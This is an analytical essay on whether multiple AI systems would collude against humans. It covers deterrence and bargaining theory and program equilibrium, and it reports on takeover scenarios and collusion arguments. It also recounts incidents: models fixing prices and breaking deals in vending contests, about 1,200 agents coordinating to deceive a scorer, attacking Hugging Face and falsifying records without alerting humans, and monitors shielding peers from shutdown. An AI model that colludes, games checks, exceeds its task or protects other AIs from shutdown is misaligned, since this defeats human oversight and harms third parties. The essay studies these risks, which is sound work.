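Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that a world of many AIs could end in disaster even if none of them were misaligned. Herd expects the first powerful AIs to follow their owners' orders, because obedience is probably easier to achieve than good values and the people who run AI projects like power. Herd thinks that as more people acquire self-improving AIs, someone will eventually order one to hide, build self-replicating factories, use them to become more intelligent, and attack once it has a working weapon.

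Herd believes that the first to attack would probably win. That would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Countries and companies often escape such dilemmas because they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a betrayal later, but a defeated AI owner would have no chance to do so. The most ruthless owner is also the most likely to attack first. If each owner had a 0.5% chance of attacking in a given year, an attack that year would be about 4% likely with nine owners and about 99% likely with a thousand.

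A commenter found a contradiction in this. Herd also thinks that a "pivotal act", in which the first powerful AI prevents anyone from building a rival, would be very difficult. But a first attack that wins is a pivotal act, so it should be very difficult too. Herd replied that an attack could succeed and still be dangerous and bloody, so decent owners would put it off and a ruthless one would not. This explains why the wrong person might attack first, but it also implies that the attack could easily fail, and Herd's argument depends on how often that happens.

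To see why, suppose an owner values victory at 100, peace at 90 and defeat at 0. A surprise attack wins 80% of the time. When it fails, the attacker gets 0 and the target keeps its 90. If both sides attack, each has a 40% chance of winning. An owner who is sure the other side will wait gets 90 from waiting and an average of 80 from attacking, so peace can last. But if the owner thinks the other side is more than about 31% likely to attack, attacking becomes the better choice, so fear alone can start a war that neither side wanted.

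Suppose that better defences reduce the success rate of a surprise attack to 60%, and each side's chance when both attack to 30%. Waiting is then the better choice however suspicious the owner is. Defences can therefore keep the peace even if most surprise attacks would succeed, which is a stronger version of Buterin's point about deterrence. But an owner who values peace at only 50 would still attack, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one values peace that little.

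Another commenter suggests sharing the gains from rapid growth so that everyone does well and peace becomes more valuable. Herd agrees that this could calm a few owners, but not the "teenagers and other malcontents" who might eventually get hold of an AI. He also notes that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far, though only nine countries have them. He concludes that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments could coexist for a time but not indefinitely, and hopes that the first groups to build one will stop others from building their own and share the benefits widely.

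Herd would therefore limit the number of powerful AIs, which makes sense if attacks usually succeed, as Herd assumes, because each new owner is then mostly another possible attacker. Naam and Buterin assume that attacks usually fail. A new owner is then mostly another defender, so it makes sense for them to want access to spread.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Governments might try to prevent a first strike by making sure that nobody gets far enough ahead to launch one. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would threaten to sabotage the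 rival's project first, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging a data centre. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but sabotage has to come before a state's AI is finished, because afterwards it may no longer be possible. For example, a state might value dominance at 100, the present balance of power at 60 and a sabotaged project at 30. It would then hold back only if it thought sabotage had at least a 57% chance of stopping its project. If its rival has a 70% chance of noticing the project in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the combined chance is only 49%, which is too low to deter the state.

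Critics have attacked both links. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. A government project would presumably be even more secretive than today's companies. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the proposal also assumes outsiders can detect a level of progress at which stopping the project still prevents smarter-than-human AI. If the visible signs come too late, so will sabotage, but states that act on earlier signs may attack ordinary commercial research.

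*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the scheme has no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. The uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if states believe AI will give its owner total dominance, they have a reason to go to war to keep a rival from getting it. They doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else, and they think carefully designed deterrence could help, preferably alongside international cooperation. On their account, a state that expects less from winning has less reason to race or to fear losing.

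Even a credible threat of sabotage would protect people only from projects that a foreign government can find and stop. A misaligned AI might already be working in both countries' companies and armies when either government realised something was wrong. The other AIs would then have to contain it, but they might side with it instead.

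## Would superintelligences side with one another against humans?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky considers a world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and predicts that the 20 will cooperate with one another but not with people. He argues that superintelligences could study one another's code closely enough to know which promises the others will keep. Humans can't do this, so they can't take part in such agreements.

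The same essay gives the example of a developer who has one AI check another's work. The first AI, whose secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, designs tiny machines. The second, whose secret goal is to fill it with paperclips, inspects the designs for danger. The first AI could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any inspector that approves its designs, even without knowing the inspector's goal. An inspector that could verify this commitment would have a good reason to approve, and people would see only that the design had passed inspection. Yudkowsky adds a version that needs no commitment, in which the first AI hides code in its plans for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The code would be written so that the inspector could recognise it but people could not.

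Karnofsky, who hopes that AIs can check one another, has also described how they could defeat humanity together even if none was smarter than a person. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In his scenario the AIs mostly behave well while companies and armies give them more to do. They wait for a chance to act together, much as a discontented population holds off revolting until a general revolt could succeed. They would also need computers that nobody could switch off, perhaps ones that human allies rented for them.

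Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies would not stop this, because the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs against the strength of all the people. But he assumes that the AIs want to cooperate against humanity, and works out what would follow. Yudkowsky's argument is meant to explain why they would want to.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

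Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same resources, worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. A treaty that splits the resources evenly gives each 50. Both would do better than war under any split that gives each more than 40, so either AI's share can fall anywhere between 40 and 60. The width of that range, 20, equals the amount that war would destroy.

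Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to exaggerate it. If both AIs in the example believe they have a 70% chance of winning, both expect 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Agreement becomes impossible once both put their chances above 62.5%. An honest statement of strength may not help, because a bluffer would make the same statement.

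The other reason is that states can't always commit to keeping a deal. Suppose that dividing the resources takes years and that one AI is improving faster, so that in a year it would win a war 90% of the time. It would then accept no less than 72, leaving its rival at most 28. The rival would do better to fight now, when it can expect 40, unless the faster AI can commit to not using its future strength. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* argues that this problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war between governments as one of them approaches superintelligence. AIs whose abilities changed from month to month would have the same difficulty committing to deals with each other.

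Some disputes are also over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon gives this explanation less weight because the parties can usually pay compensation or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid war between families.

Both of Fearon's main obstacles might disappear if two AIs could inspect each other's code and records, a kind of access no human leader can offer a rival. Neither AI would have to guess how strong the other was, and each could check whether the other would keep its word.

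### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players who can read each other's code can make binding promises, even if they meet only once and so can't punish a betrayal later. He used the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 1 each.

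Now let each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable.

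This method fails if the two programs differ by even a single space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) removes this weakness with programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. The simplest one cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will each find this proof rather than wait for each other forever. Their code can differ, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects.

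Programs can also simulate one another instead of proving things about one another. In a design by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates automatically in a small share of cases, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. The automatic cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to a much wider range of agreements. It also proves that, without a shared source of random numbers, simulation can't produce every agreement that Tennenholtz's method can.

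Tennenholtz's general theorem covers any number of players. Roughly, an outcome can be stable if each player gets at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it. In the dilemma above, that minimum is 1, so it would also be stable for one player to cooperate always and the other only half the time, for average scores of 1.5 and 4 respectively. The theorem shows that code-reading makes many agreements possible, including very unequal ones, but not which of them AIs would choose, or that they would reach any.

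Present AIs also differ from these short programs because nobody can read an AI's goals from its billions of numbers. Copies of one model are a partial exception, because Tennenholtz's program only has to compare two files, which is easy, though two copies may still have different instructions. AIs from rival companies would have to work out each other's goals from the numbers, which is close to the problem that human researchers have so far failed to solve. An AI could also show its partner one program and run another, so the partner would need to inspect the hardware. Yudkowsky assumes that superintelligences would overcome these obstacles and that humans, even with help from other AIs, would not.

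Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* that an alliance doesn't depend on code-reading. Ruthenis compares humanity to a tribe trying to play two colonial powers off against each other. The colonisers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they share a background and meet far more often. Between meetings with the tribe, they can discover its scheme, bargain over it and make each other better offers. Superintelligences could exchange many proposals in the time it takes a person to read one, perhaps hiding them in ordinary-looking text.

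The analogy has some force, but colonial history also includes alliances between colonizers and indigenous peoples. Britain and France fought each other in North America with indigenous allies on both sides, and those allies had bargaining power while the rivalry lasted. They lost much of it when France gave up its territory there in 1763. Humans who relied on a rivalry between AIs would have to worry about how long it would last.

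### A treaty that enforces itself

Two AIs that can't trust each other might build a third to hold them both to a deal. This happens in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Buterin criticised. By 2028, an American AI and a Chinese AI have different goals, neither of which their makers intended. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, while each urges its own government to build more weapons. The following year, the AIs propose peace. Under their proposal, both countries would replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which would supposedly want America and China to flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two AIs.

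Once Consensus-1 controls the machines, neither AI has to rely on the other's good faith. Either could still betray the other during the handover, but betrayal becomes less attractive as more machines switch. Suppose each side starts with machines that have a combined fighting strength of 100, and one AI breaks the deal when 30% of its machines have switched to the successor. It would have 70 left against 130, made up of the 30 it has already given up and the other side's 100. Keeping secret data centres as insurance would be risky, since the successor would be running most of the country's infrastructure and would search for them.

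For this to work, the AIs must know how to build a mind that reliably wants what the treaty specifies, which is the alignment problem their human makers failed to solve. Each must also be able to tell if the other has tampered with the design. The hardest step may be trusting each other before the enforcer exists. The two AIs conspire for about a year by then, and the scenario doesn't explain why either trusts the other. It shows that a self-enforcing treaty is conceivable but gives no evidence about how likely one is.

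### What humans could bring to the bargain

A peace treaty between AIs need not harm anyone, but it is dangerous to humans if the resources being divided include those that people live on and the AIs would lose little by leaving people out. In the example with the prize of 100, two AIs that don't care about people will give humans a share only if humans can add to the prize or threaten to destroy part of it. The table compares what the AIs could divide if they excluded humans with what everyone could divide under a settlement.

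| What humans can do | Left for the AIs if they exclude humans | Total under a settlement with humans | Most the AIs would give humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Destroy 2 before losing | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Destroy 30 before losing | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| Add 20 by working with the AIs | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Destroy 30 or add 20 | 70 | 120 | 50 |

The last column is a maximum, and skilled bargainers might reach a deal while offering much less. Human leverage would also shrink over time. People can add to the prize while AIs need them to run mines and power stations, and can threaten it while they are still able to shut down data centres. Robots and better-protected computers would reduce both figures. Humans would then face a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. An AI that promised them 20 today might have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer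 needed them, and they could not read its code to check whether it would.

Humans might instead try to recruit one AI against the other. Suppose their help raises that AI's chance of winning a war from 50% to 80%, and they ask for 10 if it wins, which leaves it 70. It can then expect 80% of 70, or 56, from fighting, which is better than the 50 it would get from an equal treaty. It would do better to sign the treaty if human help left its chance of winning below about 71%.

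But the other AI can make a counter-offer. It would expect only 16 from a war against this alliance, so it would prefer to give its rival 60 and keep 40. The recruited AI does better by accepting 60 than by fighting for 56, and humans get nothing. The humans' offer has moved 10 from one AI to the other, much as the tribe's offer helps one coloniser bargain with the other. Humans keep their ally only if the AIs can't reach this deal in time, or if the ally doesn't trust its rival to honour it. If the ally thought there was an even chance that its rival would cheat and leave it with 20, the deal would be worth only 40 on average, and it would stay with the humans. Anything that makes it hard for AIs to trust one another therefore protects humans, although it also makes war between AIs more likely.

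An AI that cares about people improves their position much more, because it has its own strength to bargain with. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a case. Two misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, join forces and gain control of weapons in many countries. A third AI is aligned and has the support of the United States, which owns far more computing power. The misaligned pair put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they offer a deal in which they keep three-quarters of outer space and the aligned AI gets the Earth and the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The aligned AI agrees and then reports the discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal.

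In this scenario, the misaligned AIs side with each other, but humans still get a lot because a war against the third AI would probably fail. This outcome depends on one developer succeeding at alignment and the government backing the right AI. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the sequence of events a bit too optimistic. If no AI cares about humans, what humans get depends on how much the winning AIs would lose by excluding them.

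### How a conspiracy could fall apart

Drexler disputes the idea that capable AIs would inevitably collude. He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, published a version of it in 2022, and repeats it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. Collusion is easiest when there are few AIs, when they are alike, when they can talk freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and when the plot can succeed without all of them. Developers can make it harder by having many different AIs propose answers to a question and others look for faults, limiting which AIs can communicate with each other, and giving each AI only the information it needs. They can also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems, so that an AI has no chance to build up trust or return a favour.

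If one informer can ruin a plot, the plot is more likely to fail as more independent AIs take part. If each AI has a 2% chance of reporting it, 20 AIs will all stay silent about 67% of the time and 100 AIs only about 13% of the time. But if the 100 AIs are copies that always make the same choice, the chance of silence is 98%. A plot that needs only half of the AIs may also survive a few informers, especially if people don't believe them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the aligned AI correctly identifies a misaligned one, but the accused AI casts so much doubt on the evidence that human experts find the results ambiguous.

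An AI may also report a plot because it suspects that a partner will report it first. Suppose a plot has a 60% chance of success and is worth 50 to the AI if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its expected value is 30, which is more than a reward of 20 for reporting it. But if the AI thinks there is an even chance that its partner will report first, the plot's expected value falls to 15, and reporting becomes the better choice. The AI also has to believe it will receive the reward, which is a problem if people are likely to shut down every AI involved.

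Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, it would be hubris to think people could keep them from doing so. He added that they might find a way around whatever arrangement was supposed to divide them. He accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but doubted that those AIs could stop stronger ones from arriving soon afterwards. Drexler answered that ruling out a promising approach to safety would require something like a theorem, and that general remarks about smart entities fall well short of that.

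Drexler has the stronger argument here because he claims only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion. Nobody has proved otherwise, and the results on program equilibrium concern what is possible between programs that can read each other's code. But his argument applies to AIs that developers have carefully separated and given narrow tasks. Companies increasingly sell agents that remember past work, exchange messages and have a lot of information about their situation. These mostly match the conditions he lists as favourable to collusion, and rival companies have no joint designer who could impose better ones.

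Misaligned AIs might also have goals that rule out a deal. If one wanted as many paperclips as possible and the other wanted as few as possible, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, so they would have no reason to form an alliance. Developers could in principle create such opponents on purpose. Yudkowsky thinks this would require far more control over an AI's goals than anyone has, and goals that arise by accident are unlikely to be exact opposites. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would compete for metal, but neither objects to the other's product as such, and both would prefer a coin toss for the universe to being switched off.

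Even AIs with much to gain from a deal may fail to agree on terms. In the prize example, every split between 40–60 and 60–40 is better for both than war, but if each AI holds out for 60, they fight anyway. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater intelligence does not automatically solve this kind of problem. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements out of the many that could be stable. Developers mostly train and test AIs on data that does not react to what the AIs do. An AI could become extremely capable this way and still be bad at interacting with others that adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AIs that make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, until fully booked restaurants stand empty.

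This is an argument about training methods, not an experimental result, and a superintelligence might learn to bargain after its developers released it. But if Trivedi and colleagues are right, Yudkowsky can't take it for granted that 20 superintelligences would reach a pact. That is only modestly reassuring for humans, who could be caught up in the resulting conflict. Collusion also doesn't always require a pact. Trivedi and colleagues point to research on pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being designed to do so.

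## What have AI agents done when they could work together?

Language models can keep prices high together without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two firms and had a separate model set each firm's prices. After every round, each model saw both prices and its own firm's sales. The researchers told each model to maximise long-term profit, but did not suggest colluding, punishing a rival or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the rival was also a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing only its own price.

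Small differences in the instructions had large effects. When the researchers repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When they instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, they reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices. The pricing was also consistent with each model responding to its rival's low price by keeping its own prices low for several rounds, then gradually raising them.

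A made-up example shows how the threat of a price war can keep prices high. Three sellers buy drinks at $1.50 and sell them at $2.15 to 300 customers a day, who choose the cheapest seller and divide evenly if prices are equal. Each seller makes a profit of $65 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it gets all 300 customers and makes $192 that day, a gain of $127. But if the other two then sell at cost for two days, it misses out on $130 in profit, so undercutting doesn't pay. A one-day price war wouldn't deter it, because it would lose only $65.

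Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer and much more capable model, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that set production quantities for several products instead of prices divided the market between them.

### Rivals that make deals and break them

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a contest in which models from different developers compete for the same customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each ran a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models knew their rivals were AIs but not which ones, according to TechFeed.

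Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It finished the year in first place with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 (about $7,000) and Kimi K3 (about $3,200). The drinks cost the sellers $1.50, so breaking the agreement hurt Sol's partners but did very little for customers, since it lowered Sol's markup only from 65 cents to 64.

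Models from different developers also made deals in other contests. Claude World, an unofficial site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rivals, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one partner, in a deal on bottled water. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a later contest against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It once planned to make a competitor dependent on it for goods and then dictate the competitor's prices.

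Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models did.

These contests come closer than any other evidence here to the case that matters most, in which AIs from different companies have competing interests. The models agreed on a plan that harmed outsiders after only a few emails, even though they could not read one another's code. But they had a reason to cheat, and at least one did so immediately. A few runs of a business game can't show how often this would happen, or whether models would keep their agreements when more was at stake.

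### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's wishes involved very little competition between them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and about 1,300 records of their work, which included their written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

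OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

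The agents soon worked out what the hidden texts were. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they started several large projects to deceive it.

The agents divided the work much as a company might. The one that had started the message board was running out of budget, so it gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer became the main organiser and sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this organiser. Other agents built shared tools, set up personal mailboxes and named one agent as the owner of each shared file.

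The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 11 July, one agent reported a way in, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part overall. They split into specialised "lanes", with a few agents directing the rest.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could give more than one. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer. None of these categories was a wish to gain power over people.

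### Giving up a task for the group

Some of the experiments needed an agent willing to risk its own task. The organiser had long-running agents find others with little budget left and ask them to volunteer. One volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its system, promised to report back, and went silent. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

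Another agent agreed to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own chances were already ruined and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It decided to go ahead for the sake of fairness, though the investigators could not confirm that it did.

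Most agents shared what they found even when they gained nothing by it, but not every agent put the group first. The agent that had invented one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, estimated the danger to its own task, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. The investigators noticed very few explicit trades and no agents that used others' work without contributing.

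A small concern for others is enough to make such sacrifices worthwhile. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others gain three expected passes in total, and the agent loses 0.05. It should volunteer if it values another's pass at more than about 1.7% of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, the threshold would be about 17%. It therefore made sense for recruiters to look for agents that were unlikely to pass.

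### Vetoes, quarrels and mistakes

The agents also developed rules for restraining one another, and sometimes followed them. One agent found that it could send emails from a computer that others had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, but first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had earlier found the first working Hugging Face login details, so it was apparently willing to break into a company's computers but not to deceive someone by email.

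In another case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was absent. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file when none came. The owner thanked the teammate on returning.

At other times the rules were nearly useless. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another told everyone to wait, found that someone had changed the shared work anyway, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Agents also confidently predicted when their systems would reset, and some hurried their plans because of a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

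Anyone on the board could use any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the sender will keep a promise, which is the harder problem for AIs that want to make a pact.

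The agents' biggest mistake was one they shared. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer, so they could have passed by submitting the hidden text. But they had read a paper describing the test and assumed that OpenAI was using a stricter scorer, so hundreds of them spent days on an obstacle that didn't exist. Working together made them far more capable but did not correct this error.

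### Nobody told a human

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but few showed restraint. The investigators found one that declined outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent acknowledged the problem and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

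A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of alerting someone, at least one would have done so with about 95% probability. None did, so each agent's chance was probably below 0.25%, far less than the 2% in the earlier example of a plot that informers could ruin. But similar models tend to make the same choice, so 1,200 silent agents are much weaker evidence than 1,200 independent decisions would be. These agents also had no obvious way to report a problem and no promised reward for doing so, so we can infer little from their silence about how agents with both would behave.

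### Copies with little to compete for

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and the other 5% or so were GPT-5.6 Sol. By the diversity measure introduced earlier, that is about 1.1 models. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own. They suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Models from rival companies might need longer to understand one another.

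The agents' interests also mostly coincided. One agent's pass did not lower another's score, so an agent could share a trick and still benefit from it. In the vending contests, by contrast, a seller that kept to an agreed price risked losing customers to its rivals. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so they may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. The investigators did not look into this explanation.

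This makes the incident much better evidence about copies of one model than about rival models. It shows that agents meant to work separately can quickly form an organisation without being told to and without a long-term plan to seize power. A company that runs a million copies of one model therefore can't treat them as a million independent safeguards. But the incident doesn't show whether superintelligences from different developers, with conflicting goals, would cooperate as easily.

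The account has important gaps. OpenAI set the period it covers and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators traced about 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their records, so they are unlikely to have missed a large group of participants.

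The investigators' conclusions about motives are less certain. They had so much material that they had to leave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that took time to discover, and the investigators can't rule out that the agents were deceptive. They also relied on Sol to search for agents that considered warning humans, so the count of three to six could be wrong.

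### How close was this to a takeover?

In a later essay, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra was describing how many agents had cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their goals were, and how much they deceived, not how likely a takeover is. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and expected leading models to be capable of this within about six months.

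In Cotra's scenario, the hidden agents recruit newer models as the company develops them, and weaken the systems meant to detect such activity. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to these models, until the agents control its operations and the development of its future AIs. By then governments and armies may depend on the same models, which would give the agents a way to gain military power.

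The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel partly agreed. After the period covered by the investigation, agents gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Patel wrote that they could have set up lasting hidden copies there, but doubted that they had, because the consequences would have been obvious by now. That argument is reasonable for agents as easy to notice as these, but less so for agents that try to stay hidden.

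A more basic objection to Cotra's assessment is that these agents were trying to pass a test. They mostly tried to fool an automated scorer and rarely thought about hiding from people. When many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the leading coordinators, the attack lost most of its momentum. A group seeking lasting control would have planned for losing those runs.

However, an ordinary goal led the agents to seek wider powers, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Of the 100 agents whose motives were classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, though the ones found were small and obvious tests. An agent that learned to hide its work from a scorer could use some of the same methods against a human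 investigator.

Getting from this incident to Cotra's scenario therefore depends on whether future agents will care about what happens after their own task ends. Agents showed early signs of this in July, when they passed on their notes as their budgets ran out and gave up their own chances in order to help others. But the agents they helped were working on the same kind of test. Nothing in the investigation shows that they wanted to control OpenAI, or that they would have kept cooperating if their goals had conflicted.

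Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a "culture of emergent cooperation" in the incident and worried that AIs might be better and much faster at coordinating than humans. The events of July support his concern about speed. It is harder to judge whether the agents coordinated better than humans, because their teamwork was impressive but they also raised false alarms, ignored instructions and shared a mistake that lasted for days.

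### Would one AI protect another from shutdown?

Using AIs to monitor one another is also risky if the monitors protect the AIs they are judging. Yujin Potter and colleagues call this behavior "peer preservation". They tested seven models from six American and Chinese developers and found significant rates of it in all seven, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

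*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes the design and a replication with five of the models. In some scenarios, a model grades another agent's work and knows that a low score will get that agent shut down. The researchers make the work bad enough that an honest grader would fail it. In another scenario, the model has to move recent files off a server before the server closes, but the other agent's model file is too old to qualify. The researchers check whether the model inflates the score, disables the shutdown mechanism, moves the old file anyway, or behaves honestly only when it thinks someone is watching.

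The experiments also vary the history between the two agents. A record of past collaboration gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In the replication, as in the original study, models usually did more to protect agents that had been good partners. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original researchers also got different results when they retested that model. The effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

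The replication's most useful test replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, protection for humans and for AIs did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to AIs as a group. They may have been reluctant to harm a colleague. But each combination of model, scenario and history had only 50 runs, so chance could shift a rate near 50% by about 14 points in either direction, and the test could easily have missed a modest preference for AIs.

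When given more time to reason, Gemini 3 Flash became more protective, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 became less so. This gives some hope that a group of monitors from different developers would not all fail in the same situations. But the replication did not test whether models treat copies of themselves differently from a rival company's models, such as whether Claude would be harsher on GPT than on another Claude.

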